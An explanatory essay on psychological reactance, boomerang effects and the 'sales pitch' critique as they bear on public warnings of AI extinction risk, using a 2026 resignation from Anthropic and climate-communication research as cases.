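# Psychological reactance and boomerang effects from alarmist AI messaging

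## What reactance is and how it differs from disbelief

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels someone is threatening or taking away. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966. Persuasion researchers have since used it to explain why some health campaigns and political appeals win over fewer people than hoped, and why a few seem to move people toward the opposite view. The idea now comes up in arguments about public warnings that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. A person who rejects such a warning may be reacting to pressure, but may also suspect a sales pitch or just think the claim is false.

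A recent warning drew most of these responses at once. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", a line Fortune used in the headline of *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Coxon also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out.

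Coxon was 27 and British, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, and had left OpenAI earlier in the year because he respected Anthropic's safety work. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he stayed at Anthropic for four months, leaving two months before his shares would have vested. TechSpot dates his move there to July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most. His own figure seems the safest. The "three years" in some headlines covers his research at both companies.

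The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared that with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Colleagues backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

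Many listeners believed the claim. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Gizmodo's staff were "gobsmacked" at the size of the reaction to what they considered "not-at-all breaking news". The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). The journalist Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, rejected the claim outright and called such talk a proven way to build market hype.

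It is tempting to file every one of the hostile replies under reactance. Brehm's theory is narrower than that.

### Brehm's theory, step by step

*A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (Brehm, 1966) starts with a freedom that a person believes they have. This can be the freedom to do something, such as smoke or buy a certain product, or the freedom to hold an opinion or decline to hold one. The person has to know about the freedom and feel able to use it. Someone who never expected a say in how AI companies train their models loses no freedom on hearing that they have none. But the same person may well expect to make up their own mind about whether AI is dangerous, and a message can threaten that freedom.

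A law, a locked door, a piece of advice or a persuasive message can threaten a freedom. A message does so when readers perceive it as an attempt to decide for them, pressure them or manipulate them, and researchers call this perception a freedom threat. Commands, absolutes and denials of choice, such as "you must" or "there is no alternative", tend to produce it. Such wording is called freedom-threatening language, or forceful language for short.

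The threat then produces reactance. Brehm treated it as a hidden state that an observer could only infer from what people did next. Later researchers measured state reactance, the reaction to a single message, usually as anger together with negative thoughts about the message.

Finally, the person tries to regain the freedom, most directly by doing the forbidden thing. If that is impossible, the forbidden thing may become more attractive. *Elimination of Phosphate Detergents and Psychological Reactance* (Mazis, Settle and Leslie, 1973) gives an example. Miami had banned phosphate detergents and Tampa had not, and Miami shoppers rated them as more effective than Tampa shoppers did.

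When a message threatens a reader's freedom to hold an opinion, the reader can restore that freedom by continuing to disagree, or by disagreeing more strongly. They can also counter-argue, by looking for reasons the message is wrong, or lower their opinion of whoever sent it, which is called source derogation. Deciding that the speaker is a crank fully restores the reader's freedom, but it may not change their opinion of AI, so reactance can be strong even when the measured attitude does not change.

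Brehm also specified what makes reactance stronger. People resist more when the threatened choice matters to them and they see no good substitute for it. Reactance also increases when the threat is blunter, affects a larger share of the freedoms a person has in some area, or implies further demands. For example, if an official bans one product, shoppers may wonder what the official will ban next. Giving a reason for a demand can reduce reactance, partly because it shows where the demand stops.

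Brehm wrote mainly about the situations that provoke reactance, but people also differ in how prone they are to it. Later researchers developed questionnaires to measure trait reactance, a person's standing tendency to resist pressure. High scorers agree, for instance, that rules make them want to resist. The same sentence can therefore seem like useful advice to one reader and an order to another.

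Coxon's posts fit this account awkwardly. They are alarming, and they contain a command ("do not underestimate the power of this technology") and an absolute ("No other human activity poses this level of danger"), but they hardly tell the reader to do anything. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for suggesting no new legislation and naming no leader who should step down.

A message can be frightening without pressuring people to comply, and the reverse is also true. A doctor can give a frightening prognosis and leave every decision to the patient, while a dull office memo about passwords can be controlling. Brehm's theory concerns the pressure, so it gives no reason to expect a claim to provoke reactance merely because it is frightening.

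A defender of the reactance explanation can answer that the demand may be implicit. If AI might kill everyone, then presumably someone has to stop building it, and a reader who enjoys using AI or earns a living from it can infer that they would lose something. Sanders's promised bill made the implication explicit within a day. This answer is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because almost any serious warning implies that somebody should change course. Researchers have to measure whether readers perceive a threat to their freedom, because they can't determine that from the text alone.

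### Suspicion of motive, and plain disbelief

A reader can reject a warning without feeling any pressure. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described one way this can happen in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), an article about how consumers cope with advertising and selling. People judge a message using their beliefs about persuaders' motives and tactics, called persuasion knowledge, along with what they know about the topic and the speaker.

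Friestad and Wright argued that recognising a tactic changes the meaning of what the speaker is doing. Suppose a shop assistant says that a jacket suits you. Once you recall that the assistant works on commission, you treat the remark as information about the assistant rather than the jacket, and give it less weight. Nobody has threatened your freedom to leave the shop, and you may feel no anger. A listener with this persuasion knowledge can also notice a tactic, think it fair, and accept the message anyway.

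People who accuse Coxon of hype are applying this kind of knowledge. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and seeking a $2 trillion valuation, and saying that its product could end the world makes the product sound very powerful. Coxon evidently expected this suspicion. He wrote in the posts that this was "not a marketing stunt", and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he had left before his equity vested. He did still own equity in OpenAI. These facts about incentives bear on a suspicious listener's reasons for doubting him, whereas a politer tone would not.

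Disbelief is simpler than reactance. The listener judges the claim improbable, whoever makes it and however they phrase it. Coxon and Hubinger's warnings left room for disbelief. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not spell out how AI systems might wipe people out. The Fortune commentary called for screenshots, emails or specific examples of technology slipping out of its makers' control. Even the editors at Axios, who thought it reckless not to take the insiders seriously, called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". A reader who wants a mechanism before accepting a forecast of extinction is applying an ordinary standard of evidence.

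People can also learn something from a warning they still disbelieve. Suppose a listener put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 1,000, heard Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, and moved to 1 in 100. This listener would still say no if asked whether AI will kill everyone, even though the warning raised their estimate tenfold.

Each of these routes to rejection should respond to a different change in the message, and that offers a way to tell them apart:

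- If the problem is reactance, softer wording should help even when the speaker and the evidence stay the same.
- If it is suspicion of motive, the same words should do better from a speaker with nothing to sell.
- If it is disbelief, neither change should do much, and better evidence should.

In practice, reactance and disbelief are hard to separate. Tenbarge put disbelief in the headline, then wrote that the industry makes apocalyptic claims to build hype and influence regulation, and objected that such claims terrorise the public. She also noted that Coxon had spent "a grand total of about six weeks" at Anthropic, or at most a few months. That could be a fair point about how much he had time to see, or it could be source derogation, and the wording doesn't show which.

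Each cause can also lead to the other. A reader who spots a sales tactic may feel manipulated, which researchers count as part of a freedom threat. In questionnaires, they commonly ask whether a message tried to manipulate the reader as well as whether it tried to pressure them, so a suspicious reader can score high even if the message contained no commands. Conversely, a reader already annoyed by the tone may look for a bad motive and find one. A survey that measures anger and suspicion at the same time cannot show which came first. An experiment that varies only the wording can at least show whether the wording triggered the reaction.

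### The boomerang effect, and how to detect one

A boomerang effect is a change in attitude or behaviour opposite to the one a message was meant to produce, measured against people who saw no message. Reviews usually trace the term to *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), by the Yale attitude-change researchers Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley, though the sociologists Robert Merton and Patricia Kendall had written about a "boomerang response" to publicity in 1944.

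The term "boomerang" is older than Brehm's theory, and it refers to a result, whereas reactance is a motive. Hovland, Janis and Kelley linked the result to several circumstances, including weak arguments from a disliked source and messages that stir up aggression or leave the audience in unrelieved emotional tension. Reactance is one possible cause among others, and a boomerang can happen without any anger or sense of pressure. For example, a listener who had vaguely supposed that the odds of an AI catastrophe were about even might be relieved to hear Hubinger's "more than 10%" and become less concerned.

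A hypothetical experiment illustrates what it takes to establish a boomerang effect. A researcher randomly assigns people to three groups and asks how concerned they are about AI, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first group reads nothing beforehand and averages 4.0. The second reads a mild warning and averages 4.6. The third reads a forceful warning with the same content and averages 4.2.

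Mean concern was 4.0 with no message, 4.2 after the forceful warning and 4.6 after the mild one. This is reduced persuasion, because the forceful warning changed concern in the intended direction but by less than the mild one did. A mean of 4.0 after the forceful warning would have meant no effect, and only a mean below 4.0 would have been a boomerang.

Now suppose the researcher saves money by dropping the group that read nothing. The results are 4.6 and 4.2, and it is easy to write that forceful warnings "backfire". But the unseen mean could be anything:

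| Mean with no message (unseen) | Change after mild warning (4.6) | Change after forceful warning (4.2) | What the forceful warning did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 | Reduced persuasion |
| 4.2 | +0.4 | 0 | No effect |
| 4.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | Boomerang |
| 4.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 | Boomerang, as did the mild warning |

All four rows fit the data equally well. If F is the forceful mean, M the mild mean and N the mean with no message, the gap between the two effects is (F − N) − (M − N) = F − M. N cancels out, so even exact values of F and M would not determine it.

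Asking the same people before and after the message is only a partial substitute, because their concern can shift between the two questions for unrelated reasons. An experiment that asked the first question before 8 September 2026 and the second after it would have picked up the effect of Coxon's posts along with that of its own warning. The effect of the posts is hard to isolate for the same reason. Lichtenberg pointed out that the American public had already turned against data centres by the time the posts appeared. A poll taken afterwards mixes their effect with that of everything else that was going on, because nobody can observe the same public without the posts.

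Even with the right comparison group, small differences can mislead. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is fairly typical for a scale like this, and each group has 100 people, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 0.42. A mean of 3.9 in the forceful group would look like a boomerang but could easily be chance. A drop of 0.1 would fall outside the margin only with more than 1,700 people in each group. The gain of 0.2 in the example would also fall within the margin at 100 per group, so a small study that finds "no effect" may have missed a modest success.

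An average can also hide a reversal. The forceful group's gain of 0.2 could occur if four-fifths of its readers rose by half a point and the rest fell by a full point. If most of those who fell were high in trait reactance, the warning worked overall but boomeranged among them. Testing for this requires comparing high-trait people who read the warning with high-trait people who read nothing. Comparing them with readers of the same warning who are lower in trait reactance would again leave out the baseline.

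## The view that alarmist warnings backfire

Some of the people most worried about an AI catastrophe want campaigners to say less about it. They share the fear in posts like Coxon's, but think most of the public will ignore or reject the message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. All four writers work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy: Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk; Jai Bhambra at the campaign agency Blue State; and Rowan Emslie at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

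They write as members of the AI safety community and believe the risk of extinction is real. Their argument is about politics. Voters rank AI below war, unemployment and climate change, and they think the technology industry's lobbying will mostly succeed while that lasts. So they judge a message by whether it would get someone to sign a petition or contact a representative. A warning could convince a great many people that the risk is real without getting them to do either.

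### Three barriers to an extinction message

One barrier is fear of death. According to terror management theory, a school of social psychology, people reminded of their mortality defend their self-esteem and worldview, and they may play down or reject the reminder. As evidence, Trippenbach and colleagues cite work on cancer care, where people are reluctant to discuss death even with those they trust, and on advertising, where reminders of death made people resist change. They expect a similar response to "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They think the bold claim catches people's attention, but most people then dismiss it.

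The theory does not clearly predict that people will dismiss the warning. Those who cling to their worldview cling to the one they already have, so someone who distrusts technology companies might welcome the warning. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of five countries, 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

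Another barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. If something doubles every six months, it grows about 1,000-fold in five years, but a person who projects the first six months forward in a straight line expects it to grow 11-fold. Even highly educated people who know about this bias make the mistake. Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias weakens scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up their own development, because readers with no feel for compounding find them unrealistic. This is disbelief rather than reactance, so a better explanation might overcome it.

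The last barrier is distance from everyday life. People remember information better when it relates to themselves, and nobody has lived through a takeover by machines. Films such as *The Terminator* supply some images but make the subject feel like fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues address a possible counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved public opinion even though its subject was also the end of civilisation. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people then alive remembered the Second World War.

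Proponents of this view also point out that roughly 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a share that has held steady through three years of prominent warnings. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by many leading researchers, but such searches stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

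A steady 60% is weak evidence that warnings do nothing, since nobody knows what the figure would have been without them, and it is no evidence that they reverse opinion. The claim about attention is also out of date. Judging by the reach of Coxon's posts, which came ten months after the paper, extinction evidently can hold the public's attention for at least a few days, though that reach doesn't show that the posts persuaded anyone.

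### What their message test measured

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran their own test in October 2025, showing 1,063 American adults 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Respondents therefore saw each message about three times, alongside varying alternatives, and the researchers used the picks to rank the messages.

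Messages about jobs came first, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

A forced ranking is useful to a campaigner choosing which of 18 messages to print on a leaflet, but it cannot show that extinction messages backfire. It has no baseline, so it could come out the same whether all 18 messages made readers more willing to act or all of them made readers less willing.

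The test also compared subjects more than tones. An extinction message may lose to one about jobs because readers care more about jobs, and a calmer extinction message might lose by just as much. Three sentences are a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single sentence can greatly change a theme's average. The mental health theme averaged well below zero, but about zero without one first-person line about an AI therapist.

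Those who hold this view propose that campaigners start with jobs, children and relationships instead of catastrophe, because people already worry about these subjects. Of the people surveyed in the five countries, 57% worried about AI's effect on employment and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about a child forming a romantic attachment to an AI. Campaigners would then steer this concern towards safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Those measures could be introduced in response to suicides linked to chatbots and later help contain a catastrophe.

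The plan might stall at age limits for chatbots, as Trippenbach and colleagues concede, or opponents might dismiss it as a moral panic. Their focus groups point to another difficulty, since people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

They never mention reactance. They describe their use of psychology as inferential and say they lack direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Their suggestion that a popular movement built around catastrophe could be "counterproductive" is a conjecture. Their data support the narrower claim that Americans find extinction messages less compelling than messages about jobs or children. In the terms used here, that is closest to reduced persuasion, except that the comparison is with a message on another subject rather than a milder one. Terror management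 is also a different mechanism from reactance. Even a gently worded message about extinction reminds people of death, so if their diagnosis is right, softening the tone would not help much.

Better-known support for an actual reversal comes from research on climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued from two experiments that dire messages threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting global warming. Among people with a strong belief in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism when they offered no solution and reduced it when they offered one. Ten years later, both men joined a plan to repeat the studies with 6,860 people. The plan, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), described the original studies as underpowered,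 meaning too small to detect such effects reliably. Since the original researchers raised this problem themselves, it is wise not to base a communication strategy on their result.

### Which freedom a warning threatens

Could reactance supply the mechanism that Trippenbach and colleagues lack? It depends on what the warning asks for, and of whom. Here is one short warning in three versions:

- **Claim only:** "Many AI researchers think that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone."
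- **Claim and command:** "Many AI researchers think that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. You must act now. Cancel your subscriptions and call your representative today."
- **Claim and closed debate:** "Many AI researchers think that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. No serious person doubts this any more."

All three versions are equally frightening, but only two threaten the reader's freedom. The claim on its own does not, because the reader can accept, reject or ignore it. The command threatens freedom of action. The last version contains no instructions, but it threatens the reader's freedom to hold an opinion by labelling anyone who doubts the claim as not serious.

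The two threats should also produce different reactions. A reader who resents the command can restore the freedom by keeping the subscription, and may still think AI is dangerous. A reader who resents being told that the debate is over would most obviously restore the freedom by doubting the claim. A study that measured only willingness to act, or only belief, could therefore miss one of these reactions.

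The best evidence on whether reactance depends on who is asked to change comes from research on climate change. In *Is it Up to Me or Them?*, Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2023) gave 623 people an online article about transport. The article called either for individuals to change how they travel or for new policies, in more or less controlling language. Readers of the individual appeals perceived a greater threat to their freedom, argued back more and supported the recommendations less. Controlling language also increased the perceived threat.

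In *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (2024), the same three psychologists varied both how threatening the danger sounded and who had to act, which comes close to separating the effect of alarm from the effect of the demand. Appeals to individuals again produced more reactance than appeals for policy. The more threatening versions raised fear but did not significantly increase reactance to the individual appeals.

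Advice about personal behaviour can also weaken people's belief in a problem. Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), in *Don't Tell Me What to Do*, ran a survey experiment with 1,915 people and varied whether a climate message recommended voluntary changes in behaviour or new laws. Recommending changes in behaviour had what looks very like a boomerang effect. It made people less willing to cut their own emissions. It also lowered their trust in climate scientists and their belief that climate change is speeding up, whoever the message came from.

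A message that backfires can also damage its sender's credibility. A later German experiment by Bilfinger and others compared scientists with activists. Readers rated both lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence when they appealed to individuals, according to *When communication meets reactance*, a University of Hamburg blog post from Climate Matters. This effect, called source derogation, could outlast the message.

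Most prominent AI warnings do not ask people to change their own habits. The Center for AI Safety's statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. A 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, asked AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. Both make demands of companies and governments, so someone who uses a chatbot to write emails could agree with either and keep using it. Based on the climate evidence, such warnings should provoke less reactance than advice to change personal habits, which weakens the case for blaming reactance when people reject them.

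A call to ban chatbots would be different, since a ban would take something away from the people who use them. According to Popular Science's *Why forcing people to go green can backfire*, researchers who surveyed more than 3,000 Germans concluded that forced lifestyle changes, such as bans on driving in city centres, can weaken green values even among people who already care about the climate. Many people became attached to AI tools only in the last few years, so they might accept a ban on them more easily than one on driving, but people whose income depends on the tools would be unlikely to. Reactance also grows when a demand implies others to come, so a call to pause training could provoke it in users who see a pause as the first step towards a ban.

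Facts alone can irritate people too. LMU Munich's *Exploring emotional reactions to climate change communication* describes two experiments in which German researchers showed Instagram users posts on subjects such as cutting down on air travel. One experiment had more than 500 participants and the other more than 1,100. Some posts gave only facts, and others added pressure to take personal responsibility. The posts with added pressure produced more reactance, but the facts-only posts also produced some. In their comments, people who had read only facts more often questioned the quality of the science or suggested alternatives, while those under pressure complained about their freedom. A warning that only states a claim may therefore still provoke reactance, since readers can infer a demand from it.

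A message can cause some irritation and still succeed. Rode (2022) pooled 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants, on telling people that climate scientists agree. This message is similar to "no serious person doubts this" but milder, because it reports what experts think without insulting people who disagree. The message moved attitudes in the intended direction by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect did not differ significantly by political affiliation, and the study found little evidence of backfire, even though conservatives may resist such messages.

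### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

A demand on somebody else can provoke rejection. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people doubt a problem when they dislike the remedy that usually comes with it. Logically the two are separate, since a carbon tax can be a bad idea even if the world is warming. But admitting the problem makes the remedy harder to refuse. Troy Campbell told Duke Today that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem" (*Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 2014).

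In their best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, followed by a proposed policy. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of regulation, and others read about a free-market approach built on green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market approach. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

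Campbell and Kay then looked for the same tendency among liberals, using crime. Participants read about violent home break-ins together with a proposal to loosen or tighten gun laws. When the proposal was to loosen them, people who favoured gun control were more inclined to play down how often break-ins happen. This suggests that the tendency isn't limited to conservatives or to environmental issues.

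The results are less certain than their fame suggests, because each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. Even if the climate experiment was the largest and half its participants were Republicans, only about 47 Republicans read each version. With groups of that size, the 33-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points, so the true gap could be roughly 15 to 50 points. The figures also compare one remedy with another, so they can't show whether regulation put Republicans off or the free market won them over.

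Later evidence is mostly indirect. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy among Democrats, independents and Republicans. They noted that solution aversion would produce this pattern, but so would people seeing no need for the policy because they doubt the problem. In a larger test of a related idea, *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) examined whether 4,000 American adults talk themselves out of believing in human responsibility for climate change because the belief is inconvenient, and found no evidence that they do. The study did not vary the proposed remedy, so it is not a failed replication of Campbell and Kay, but it does make it harder to assume that inconvenient remedies explain much public denial.

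Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who dislike regulation, or who enjoy AI or profit from it, will rate the danger lower when a warning comes with a call to halt development than when it comes with a call for, say, more safety research. People who would welcome a halt should show no such drop. Polite wording shouldn't help, because the first group objects to the policy. Once a halt is the best-known remedy, even a warning that proposes nothing may bring it to mind.

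An experiment could check this by borrowing the design of *Controversy matters*, in which people read a scientist's warning about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The warning came with no remedy, with a law to inform the public, or with a law to regulate and mandate solutions. In an AI version, the law to regulate and mandate solutions would be a halt. The experiment would also need a group that read nothing in order to detect a boomerang effect.

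Some people who warn about AI catastrophe conclude that careful companies should build the most powerful systems before careless ones do. The gun study suggests that a reader who distrusts AI companies may start to doubt the danger because they dislike this remedy, just as a Republican who dislikes a carbon tax may doubt the danger of climate change.

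## The view that extinction warnings are a sales pitch

Many critics of the AI industry think extinction warnings serve mainly to attract investors. They hear the claim that a product could kill everyone as a boast about how powerful it is. A company that says careful developers must build dangerous AI before careless ones do is also giving investors a reason to fund it.

Critics call this criti-hype, a term that Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase that Richard Seymour revived in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel mostly criticized outsiders, such as academics and film-makers who believed what technology companies said about their own power and then denounced them for it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*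 recalls the journalist Joseph Bernstein's similar complaint about social media. He argued that alarm over Facebook's power to swing elections supported its sales pitch to advertisers, who pay for the power to persuade.

The people warning about AI were often also selling it. Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times in 2023 that OpenAI wanted the doomsaying because it was selling fearsome power. Vinsel applied his idea to AI doom on a VICE podcast.

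Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, took the argument further in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They describe people who promise that AI will solve everything and people who fear it will kill everyone as sharing the same basic view. Bender said in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that both groups think AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome.

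This criticism fits some people better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which suggests they don't consider it inevitable. Hanna's own example was Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, who she said works at OpenAI. He had resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly.

Coxon's resignation gave the argument a much larger audience, and three essays published within about a month of it make the case well. Seymour thinks the companies use the risk to justify building AI themselves, though he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the press for letting the industry set the terms of debate. He argues that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations ordinary people cannot understand, and now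 seems to believe it. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, quotes Coxon's statement that this is not a marketing stunt and replies that a warning can be both alarm and advertising.

The better versions of this view do not accuse anyone of lying, but they combine four claims that need separate evidence: that warnings of danger advertise AI's power to investors, that they invite rules that shut out rivals, that they draw attention away from present harms, and that the predictions lack evidence. Jones (2026) makes all four claims in about a page in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, but still calls the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons serious.

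### Danger as an advertisement

Serazio argues that companies seeking record valuations need to be selling record-breaking technology. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails."

People who hold this view usually cite timing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation seventeen days later. The article argues that the essay is a pitch to investors as well as a warning, because "we are the responsible ones" is both a moral claim and a reason to back Anthropic over its competitors.

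Seventeen days is a short time to arrange a $30 billion investment, so talks had probably begun before the essay appeared. Anthropic may have timed the essay to help them along, but the company raises money so often that almost anything Amodei publishes will come shortly before a funding round. Investors also had an ordinary reason to pay more, since Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion over nine months of 2025 and had reached about $65 billion by August 2026. To show that the warnings raised the price, someone would need to find investors who paid more because of them, since the timing alone is not enough evidence.

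The supposed sales pitch must also be aimed at investors and perhaps business customers, because fear is a poor way to win over consumers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* makes this distinction and reports that several AI chief executives were privately nervous about a movement to ban AI. Serazio's own research supports it. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, so AI companies evidently prefer a positive message when they advertise to consumers.

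### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one company in it, shapes regulation to its own advantage. The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

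Sacks was answering "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

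Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. California's SB 53, which Anthropic had backed, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. It exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He had already told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

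The exemption is a good answer on start-ups, since SB 53 requires nothing of a young company, but a weaker one on larger rivals. Anthropic had already published a safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring one meant little extra work for it and also bound competitors that might have preferred to publish less. Still, OpenAI, Google and Meta can easily afford to write such a document, so the law does little to protect Anthropic from them.

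Sacks renewed the charge in August 2026, and Kahn (2026) reported the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Sacks warned of an agency like the American offices that license drivers, where companies would wait for approval of their AI models. Regulatory capture is a more realistic worry with such an agency, because a rich company can survive a long delay that would bankrupt a small one. Kahn accepts that large firms usually find it easier to comply with rules, but notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

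Listeners can apply persuasion knowledge to Sacks too, since venture capitalists benefit when start-ups face fewer rules. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called Sacks's accusation convenient for the administration and some of Anthropic's competitors. He thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but accused the company of making it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

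Even if Sacks is right about the strategy, a company can want self-serving rules for a real hazard. Established drug companies may well benefit from strict testing requirements that newcomers struggle to meet, but untested drugs are still dangerous.

### Present harms

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, asked participants at a forum for their "P(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Bender and Hanna open their book with this scene because they think he asked the wrong question. Hanna would rather he had asked about sexual deepfakes of adults and children, automated targeting in Gaza, or software that judges students' exams. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers the environmental damage AI companies cause the greater threat.

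In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that exaggerating what AI can do encourages its use in war and health care before it is ready, and makes inexperienced users more likely to trust wrong answers. Hype would then be a cause of present harm as well as a distraction from it. But this argument seems to fit advertisements that promise miracles better than it fits extinction warnings, since a hospital manager who believed that AI might kill everyone would have an extra reason to hesitate before installing it.

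The essays' claim that extinction talk crowds out other concerns depends on attention being limited. In a Senate forum it is, and an hour spent on extinction leaves less time for deepfakes. Over several months, however, a frightened member of the public may become more interested in every kind of AI harm. The essays assert the crowding-out effect, but testing it would require showing people a warning and then asking how much they care about present harms.

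### Whether the predictions have any evidence behind them

*The AI Con* calls the evidence for catastrophe scenarios thin and perhaps nonexistent, in a passage that Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) reproduce in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. The computer scientist Cal Newport says outright that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) makes a narrower claim in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but thinks many other AI risks are real, and he credits Coxon with revealing what people inside the companies think.

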